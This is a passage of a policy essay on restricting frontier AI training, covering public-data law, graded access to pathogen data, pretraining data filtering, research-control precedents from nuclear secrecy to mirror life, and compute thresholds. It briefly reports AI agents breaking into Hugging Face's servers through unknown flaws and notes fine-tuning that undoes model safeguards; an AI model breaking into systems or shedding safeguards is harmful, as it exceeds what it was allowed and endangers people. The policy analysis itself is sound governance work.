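Several laws already limit what people may do with material that anyone can view. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping, which means automatically collecting images from the internet or security cameras without looking for particular people. The Act's stated reason is that the practice adds to a feeling of mass surveillance and can seriously violate privacy. Someone who posts a holiday photograph shows their face to whoever visits the page, but a face-recognition database would let a stranger photograph them in the street and find out who they are.

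The European Commission's guidelines say that the ban does not cover collecting faces to train a model that generates pictures of invented people, because such a model does not identify anyone. Whether the ban applies to a set of photographs therefore depends on what the developer uses them for.

Clearview AI, an American firm, did the most to provoke such laws. It copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites, turned each face into a numerical description, and sold police forces a service that finds matching pictures. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it under a 2008 Illinois law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting such descriptions. Clearview answered that the photographs were public, but a judge refused to dismiss the case. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide.

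The Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024 for building the database without a legal basis and failing to inform the people in it. The authority noted that earlier fines by other European regulators did not seem to have changed the company's conduct. A rule about public data can be hard to enforce when the data are online and the company is abroad.

European data-protection law covers information about identifiable people even if they published it themselves, because they keep an interest in how others use it. A developer therefore needs a legal basis for training on it. Asking millions of people for consent is impractical, so developers usually rely on "legitimate interest", which requires that the processing be necessary for a lawful purpose and that people's own interests not outweigh that purpose. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which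 brings together the national authorities, accepted that this basis could cover training, depending partly on whether people could reasonably have expected the use. The board also said that authorities could order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained model if milder measures were not enough. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users, who had been able to object beforehand.

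Copyright protects authors' control over copies of their work and their income from it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, an exception that allows some uses without permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to give up any model. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles. The case was still going on in September 2026, when the Justice Department backed OpenAI, according to Lau and colleagues.

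All these rules contradict the second or third premise of the public-data argument, since they treat some kinds of collecting and copying differently from reading. That helps supporters of restrictions only a little, because the rules protect particular people. If everyone in a photograph collection agreed to its use, the privacy objection would largely disappear, and a copyright owner can sell a licence. But a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus would be just as dangerous if every virologist whose papers it had learned from had consented and been paid.

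Privacy and copyright law also do not limit what a model can do. The Apertus team respected website owners' opt-outs and still had trillions of tokens to train on. A company with enough money can license data it may not use without permission, or find a substitute. These laws are therefore of little help to a legislature worried about dangerous capabilities, except to show that the public availability of data is not a complete defence for training on it.

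### Graded access to pathogen data

A few researchers do want to restrict data for safety reasons. Most of their proposals are about biology, because specialised models in that field depend heavily on their training data. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), biological AI tools will probably keep needing large datasets to learn patterns from.

The most detailed proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), cites two models whose developers excluded viral data from training. ESM3, which designs proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when viral proteins were left out. Evo 2, which models DNA, was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, and it did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

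Bloomfield and colleagues therefore sort data by what it could teach a model, and propose stricter access for each step up:

| Biosecurity Data Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of who downloads what |
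| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals | Proof of identity as well |
| 3 | How viruses that probably infect humans spread, cause disease and evade immunity or treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than the natural strains | Screening beforehand, inside a secure computing environment |

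In a secure environment, researchers bring their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. If they train a model on high-hazard data there, they may not take the weights out.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, committees would review those decisions by a fixed deadline, and researchers could appeal to a separate body. The rules would apply to private companies as well as researchers with government grants. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Jassi Pannu, one of the scheme's designers, gives the share of data affected as about 1%.

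The scheme covers only newly created data, which matters for the public-data argument. It would stop certain data from becoming public without withdrawing anything that is already public. This avoids the trouble the government ran into with Morland and Hansen.

Mark and Scher describe a precedent for withholding results before publication. American scientists kept secret a wartime finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The secrecy worked partly through luck, since a correct German measurement would have made it pointless.

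Bloomfield and colleagues also base the scheme on an assumption that may be wrong, that a model needs laboratory results about what viruses do and cannot work this out from genetic sequences alone. They acknowledge that several models already predict the fitness of viruses from sequences, and that they would need to revise their levels if this worked well enough in general. A great many sequences are already public, so controls on new data might then come too late.

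Another objection is that restrictions could slow the response to an epidemic. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026), a shorter version of the proposal, would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, argues that a panel would probably act too slowly. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using data on how the virus enters cells before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work would probably have fallen under the top two levels, and a panel would have had to recognise the emergency before anyone knew its scale. A law could avoid the delay by making data on any new human outbreak open until a panel decides otherwise, but that would leave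 some of the most sensitive data unprotected while people are producing a lot of it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of a model while leaving it on the web. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens. By the usual formula, training each model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/300 of the compute used in the Apertus run.

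Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats and let through those with fewer than two, which made up more than 90% of the collection. A small language model then read the remaining documents and judged whether each was about the unwanted topics. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

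To see what the models had learned, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% right, so they dropped questions that models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model had to assess each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, but not as low as models with the best safeguards that developers add after training. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

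Filtering most outperformed other safeguards when someone tried to undo them. Earlier safeguards for open models had typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training, while filtering withstood 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, with no harmful intent, also quickly weakened the other safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

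The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering is also effective and selective in models of proteins. But people who have the filtered-out data can often restore much of the removed knowledge. The effort this takes varies greatly between models.

These results are promising for legislators who want to allow open-weight models, because a duty to filter training data would not ban training or releasing a model, or restrict what people can read. The evidence is thin, though. The *Deep Ignorance* models are small by current standards, and the questions test factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. It is also unclear whether a much larger model could work out the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

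Someone would also have to decide what to remove. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu complains that no expert guidance exists on which data are risky, so some developers exclude viral data based on their own best guess. A word search that removes a twelfth of all documents will remove many harmless ones. Such mistakes matter more when a government sets the list and punishes developers who depart from it than when a developer chooses its own.

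### When the public origin of the data should count

The case for restricting a model to keep information from people is weaker when that information is already public. Banning a model because it could recite a published textbook would do almost nothing for safety, since anyone who wanted the textbook could borrow it. The injunction against The Progressive likewise stopped serving its purpose when the Madison newspaper printed Hansen's letter.

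Most real cases are less clear, because a model can select, combine and explain public facts, not only repeat them. A regulator should compare what someone could do with the model to what the same person could do with a search engine and a good library. The public sources are a good argument for not restricting the model if it only saves an expert an afternoon's work, but a weak one if it lets an untrained person do what used to take a team of specialists. The answer will also change as search tools improve and other models become freely available.

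It doesn't matter that the training data are public when the danger comes from an ability rather than from particular information. The agents that entered Hugging Face's servers in July used flaws that nobody had known about, so no document in the training data could have described them. Reinforcement learning can build skills that go well beyond anything the model has read. A developer could start with only public, fully licensed text and still end up with a model that breaks into computers. The developer's right to read the text doesn't affect whether it must keep the model contained.

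A legislature that wants to restrict training should therefore base its case on what the model would enable beyond what public sources already do, and should leave people free to read and discuss those sources. The government would then bear the burden of proof, and the evidence may be hard to produce for a model that does not exist yet. Developers need a better defense than the fact that their data are public. They would have to show that the model adds little to what people can already do, or that they can control what it adds.

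## Comparing the proposal with controls on dangerous research

Supporters of limits on AI training often point out that scientists and governments have restricted dangerous research before. Legislators can learn from these precedents which restrictions people obeyed and what drawbacks those restrictions had. But a precedent is useful for AI only if the conditions that made it work also exist for AI.

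To check this, one can ask what the restriction forbade, who it applied to, whether it was an informal agreement, a grant condition or a statute, why people obeyed it, and what happened afterwards. The last answer is the easiest to misread, because when no disaster follows a restriction, the restriction may have prevented one or there may never have been much danger.

### Nuclear physics

In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, began asking colleagues not to publish experiments that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. A group in Paris led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published its results that spring. Szilard had more success the next year. According to a history of American classification cited by Mark and Scher, he was perhaps the first to withhold a paper, in February 1940. Later that year, American journals began sending papers on uranium to a committee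 of physicists, who advised which to withhold.

Nobody could punish a physicist for ignoring the committee, but the arrangement worked because few people understood the subject, most of them knew each other, and they feared the same enemy. It kept the American finding about graphite from German scientists, though a German mistake helped. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

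After the war Congress put secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The Act's category of "Restricted Data" covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing materials such as enriched uranium and plutonium, and on using those materials to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a professor came up with it and no official has seen it. Passing it on is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or to give a foreign country an advantage.

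Prosecutors rarely use these provisions, partly because a public trial might reveal more than the leak did. In 2008 they charged Ben-Ami Kadish, a former US Army engineer, with passing documents to an Israeli agent. Some of the documents contained Restricted Data, but the prosecutors relied on espionage law. Only one court has ruled on secrecy from creation, in the case against The Progressive.

The Act also controlled materials. It gave a government commission a monopoly over fissile material, and when Congress let private companies build reactors in 1954, it required licences. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies, and nine states now have nuclear weapons, but there is no public evidence that any terrorist group or private organisation has one. Mark and Scher think secrecy may have contributed indirectly to keeping the bomb from such groups. Control of the materials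 probably explains more, since a freelance writer and a computer programmer each worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates without getting any closer to having one.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some worried that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape the laboratory and spread. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not naturally have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Berg had already postponed an experiment of the second kind. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

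About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, which made agreement easier. The participants replaced the pause with containment requirements that increased with an experiment's apparent risk, from ordinary good practice up to sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, would have to wait.

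The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. An institution that broke them could lose its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unapproved genetic treatment on two patients abroad and lost several NIH grants as a result.

Companies that spent their own money were free to ignore the NIH guidelines, though most promised to follow them. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have bound everyone, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are, did pass a law, which from 1977 applied the guidelines to all recombinant DNA work in the city, whoever paid for it.

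The danger turned out to be smaller than the Berg committee had feared. Government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed no federal approval. The pause had been short, most of the researchers had the same funder, and experiments could test how dangerous the research was. Those experiments suggest the danger was small, so the restriction may have prevented very little harm.

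Privately funded research can still fall outside the guidelines. According to NIH (2026), they bind the institutions it supports as a condition of their awards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft replacement that would also cover natural pathogens and toxins. It would apply to all such research at any institution with NIH funding, including projects funded by others. The agency asks the public how it might encourage institutions without NIH funding to comply voluntarily.

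### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but hardly ever spread between people. NIH had helped pay for both projects. In December a government advisory board recommended that journals publish the results without the details that would let others repeat them.

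In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such experiments, which lasted a year. The board changed its mind in March after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his manuscript to the journal. By the time officials were arguing about publication, the viruses existed, the teams had written up their methods, and the government funding had been spent.

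Later American policy therefore focused on the decision to fund an experiment. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause affected 21 projects, of which NIH later exempted 10. It lasted until December 2017, when the health department began sending the riskiest proposals to a review panel. NIH and other agencies forwarded only a handful of proposals in the next five years, and critics complained that funders were deciding which of their own projects needed review.

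A broader policy, issued in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded research of this kind and told officials to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

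It bars federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and that either aim at one of seven outcomes or run a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, transmissible or resistant to treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. If a project only might lead to such an outcome, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. The body can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared no such risk. Scientists who unexpectedly find themselves doing prohibited work must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from new federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

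In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director described the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. However, the policy prohibits only federal spending on such research. The government acknowledges in a footnote that it would need a new statute to stop all such work by American organisations. Research institutions that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and ignoring this advice may hurt their chances of getting federal money later.

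Scientists disagree about whether the new policy restricts the right research. Earlier rules relied heavily on lists; the 2012 policy, for example, covered 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment. A list is easy to apply but misses dangers nobody thought to include. The new policy covers any agent and depends on what specialists would expect to happen, so researchers have to guess how a reviewer will judge their work. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. ASM, the American microbiologists' society, objects that the broad categories will slow the response to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the society's chief strategy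 officer said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead.

The interim suspension has also delayed research. Some 40 projects that the government halted in 2025 are still on hold, according to 虎嗅网. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The new policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance in one place and 180 in another, and the shorter deadline passed on 17 November 2026. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still showed the suspended NIH work as paused. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* gives no end date for the pause and says only that NIH must first set its own requirements. A legislature that wants to pause AI training while it writes permanent rules should expect similar delays unless it sets an end date.

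The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models or using them to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a government list of concern. The rules do apply once a researcher proposes to make a designed agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose to have an interagency group monitor AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it.

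### Mirror life

The American pathogen policies followed experiments that scientists had already done, whereas scientists are asking for a restriction on mirror life before anyone can make it.

Living things build their proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars. Chemists can make mirror images of these molecules, and might one day assemble a whole bacterium from them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* against building one. Immune systems and many of the viruses that kill bacteria recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and persist in the environment.

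The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerges that the bacteria would be safe. It thought nobody would be able to make them for at least a decade. It did not object to making mirror-image molecules, some of which could be good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

The July 2026 policy prohibits federal funding for certain research outcomes, including the creation of mirror organisms. According to 虎嗅网, no government had banned the research by law as of September 2026. Some scientists think a ban would be premature.

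The restriction on mirror bacteria means giving up little, because few people would gain from a living one, no company has built a business on one, and the useful chemistry can continue. The restriction also has not been seriously tested, since nobody is yet able to break it. It is too late to restrict today's AI models with so little loss, but the comparison fits better for systems far more capable than any that exist. Those systems are hard to describe, because AI developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, whereas biologists would recognize a mirror bacterium if they saw one.

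### What frontier training has in common with these cases

The table sets a limit on frontier training beside the precedents.

| Case | What it restricts | Who must obey | Why they obey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists' secrecy, 1940 | Publishing work on fission | Those who agreed | Fear of Germany | Germany missed one key finding; a Soviet physicist noticed the silence |
| Atomic Energy Act, from 1946 | Sharing weapons data; holding fissile material | Everyone in the United States | Criminal law, licences, scarce materials | Nine nuclear states, no known private owners |
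| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Certain experiments, later only those without containment | Volunteers, then NIH-funded institutions | Agreement, then grants | No known disaster; rules soon relaxed |
| Pathogen research, from 2012 | Making pathogens more dangerous | Federally funded researchers | Grants | Repeated pauses and new policies; private work largely free |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Creating mirror organisms | Volunteers, and federally funded researchers since 2026 | Agreement and grants | Nobody can make one yet |
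| Frontier AI training (proposed) | Training above a set limit | A few large companies | A new statute, perhaps backed by control of chips | Unknown |

The proposal most resembles controls on dangerous research in the kind of harm that supporters of a limit fear. Nobody can take back an escaped pathogen or a leaked model, which favours intervening early, as American policy on pathogens came to do. But the dangers of nuclear weapons and pathogens were better established. By 1946 people knew what an atomic bomb could do, and natural influenza had killed tens of millions of people, whereas the AI break-ins of 2026 did limited damage.

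A limit on frontier training would also apply to very few organisations, which would make inspection and licensing fairly cheap. But the recombinant DNA rules worked even though they covered many laboratories, because those laboratories mostly depended on the same funder.

The bottleneck in materials matters most. Belfield compares the AI supply chain with the equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls because it has both civilian and nuclear uses. Each of those items has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield wrote in 2024 that if spending kept growing as it had, a training run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts of power and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. No university or start-up could afford that. Belfield concedes that the nuclear comparison would be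 much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Every additional nuclear bomb needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium, but copying a trained AI model costs almost nothing. Even if chips stay scarce, controlling them therefore protects the public only while nobody publishes or steals the model's weights. In this respect AI is less like nuclear weapons than like encryption software, which anyone could copy even when American export rules treated it as a munition.

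AI is also much more useful than anything else in the table except recombinant DNA. In 1946 hardly anyone outside government had a use for plutonium, so a monopoly deprived few people. A limit on training would affect people who want better models for programming, medicine or study and have no interest in weapons. Recombinant DNA became a large industry, and its rules loosened quickly. The new evidence of safety was a good reason to loosen them, but companies hoping to sell insulin and other products probably helped keep Congress from passing a law. AI companies would have much more to lose and could be expected to lobby harder.

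AI developers' private funding also creates a legal problem. The American biology rules got most of their force from grants, but investors and customers pay for frontier models. A government could attach conditions to its AI contracts, but companies could turn those contracts down, so a limit that bound every developer would need a statute. The Atomic Energy Act is the only national law in the table that binds private citizens generally. When Congress passed it, the government already owned nearly all the nuclear factories and materials, so Congress did not have to take anything away from an existing industry.

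Finally, experts disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, and it is hard to see what would settle the argument. The biologists at Asilomar disagreed too, and James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, thought by then that the pause should simply end. But they could test their fear directly, and results from one virus in one strain of bacteria helped them judge many similar experiments. A safety test of one AI model is less useful for judging the next, as the gap between Anthropic's own models in the same simulation suggests. A pause would give AI researchers time to develop better tests, but unlike the biologists in 1974, they could not say which result would justify lifting it.

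The licensing of nuclear materials is the best of these models for a limit on frontier training, because it binds private companies and takes effect before they have built anything dangerous. Asilomar, the more popular comparison, is a better guide to what the companies might agree among themselves. Neither precedent helps much once a capable model's weights are public.

### Classifying AI research

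Mark and Scher propose going further than a limit on training. Their paper discusses a system of government approval for training and releasing models, and a law that would let agencies classify some AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. Researchers, including those at universities and private companies, could publish classified findings only after the government declassified them. Mark and Scher consider both policies sound but do not say that they should take priority over others.

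The best reason for classifying research is that a limit on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. This comparison understates the problem, because a country still needs fissile material to build a bomb however much nuclear physics it knows, whereas a better training method can let a developer get the same result with fewer chips. If such methods spread freely, the legal limit would have to keep falling until it covered universities and small firms.

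Mark and Scher acknowledge that a ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable damage. For nuclear weapons it could point to the bomb's known effects, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The 2026 breaches have since made the risk less speculative, though stealing a database does far less harm than destroying a city.

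Secrecy would also be harder to enforce than it was for nuclear weapons, because someone who reads a leaked AI paper may be able to start work on an ordinary computer. Mark and Scher give the example of Jack Teixeira, an American guardsman arrested in 2023 after secret military documents spread through chat rooms on Discord. The government will struggle to control ideas that thousands of researchers in many countries are working on at once if it cannot protect its own top-secret files.

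No American agency has the authority to do the classifying, and Mark and Scher doubt that a president could get it from the Defense Production Act, a law meant to increase the supply of materials for defence. Congress would have to grant it in clear terms. Even then, a major rule can take as much as eight months, not counting the time needed to write it: up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 days in a final review. Approval to collect a new set of information from companies can take a further 208 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this process, which would make it faster but would also remove some of the public's protection against a badly drafted secrecy rule.

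Large AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons. Classification would stop their employees from taking those methods to competitors, but much of the burden would fall on people who publish, such as academics and open developers like the Apertus team. Some of them study how to make models safer, and that work is hard to separate from the rest. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's wishes, and it then helped turn language models into successful commercial products. An official deciding in 2017 whether to classify that research would have had good arguments either way.

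## Setting the limit: compute, capability or size of company

A rule on AI training has to describe a model that does not exist yet, whereas a rule on pathogen research can name a virus or describe an experiment. Developers and any regulator that must approve a training run need to know whether the rule applies before the developers commit months of work and millions of dollars to the run.

Lawmakers usually choose a quantity, set a threshold, and place heavier duties on whoever reaches it. For example, American law treats banks with at least $250 billion in assets as systemically important. Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking when someone can first measure the quantity, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can check the measurement.

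Before a training run, a developer knows its own revenue and normally estimates the computation required, if only to budget for it. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. A fourth option is to set the limit by number of users, as the EU does when it applies stricter rules to online platforms with 45 million monthly users, but a model's user numbers are known far too late for a rule on training.

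### Compute thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which no known model had reached. Developers of models above it had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower, because specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller size. ESM3 and Evo 2, the two biological models whose developers left viral data out of training, each took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

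The order also required reports on large clusters of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the limit for reporting as 10²⁰ FLOP/s, along with a requirement that the machines have fast connections between them. At full speed, a cluster at that limit would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

That same month, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

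Under a threshold now in force, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest this classification. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results, the size of the training data or whether the model has 10,000 registered business users. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose. Developers of those models have lighter duties unless the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

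California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed after vetoing SB 1047, has been in force since January 2026. It returns to a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models, and the largest companies must also publish a safety framework.

None of these thresholds forbids anyone to train a model.

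### Compute thresholds in treaty proposals

Several proposals for international agreements include bans. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which give numerical limits. The paper calls a limit "strict" if the activity is prohibited above it and "regulated" if the activity needs a licence or monitoring.

The four, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

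| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Monitoring: 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Licence: 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Licence: 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

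The lowest compute threshold for a ban is a thousandth of the highest. Training Apertus, the Swiss universities' open model, took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues would have banned. That is below every other FLOP limit in the table, but the training cluster was fast enough to need a licence under Miotti's and Aguirre's schemes. Even the small models that O'Brien and colleagues trained to study a safety measure in *Deep Ignorance* were large enough to need monitoring under Scher's scheme.

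The figures are also less settled than they look in a table. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of a figure used in regulatory proposals, and do not derive it from any estimate of danger.

### How a fixed limit ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is

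C(t) = C(0) / rᵗ

where C(0) is the amount needed at the start. Ho and colleagues, who put models tested on different benchmarks onto a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated *r* at about six. The middle column below applies their rate to a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column uses a much slower rate.

| Years later | FLOP needed if *r* = 6 | FLOP needed if *r* = 1.9 |
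|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

At the faster rate, matching a model that is just over the American limit today would take less computation than the European limit in about 15 months. In three years, it would take less than Apertus did. After those three years, a developer staying just under a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model that would have taken 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start.

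The slower rate comes from an experiment by Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained models using different combinations of the publicly known training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American threshold.

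That probably explains some of the gap. Davidson (2026) says in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small runs and a lot for large ones. In his invented example, one technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The third year of the faster calculation is therefore its weakest part, because it assumes that savings found in very large runs carry over to runs 200 times smaller. I would not want a legislature to rely on 4.6 × 10²³ as a forecast. But even at the slower rate, a limit loses almost half its strength every year.

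On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company later clarified that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training.

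A threshold that no known model had reached in 2023 would therefore miss most of what one of the top companies released in 2026, though it might still catch the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, points out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could have exceeded the threshold even if most models did not. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since have cut the compute needed to a third of that. If so, the next model of that strength would need about 10²⁶ FLOP, right at the threshold.

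Outsiders had been guessing at these numbers for years, and their guesses were too high. Ansari notes that the American, European and British approaches all rely on developers' own reports, with no independent way to verify them.

### Distillation and longer running

Distillation, a common technique that trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, further weakens the link between training compute and ability. The student learns from answers the teacher has already worked out, so it needs far less computation than the teacher did. By the usual formula, a student with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of a teacher's text uses 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, about one two-thousandth of the compute used to train a 10²⁶ FLOP teacher. The student will usually be weaker than the teacher, but it may be much stronger than its FLOP total suggests.

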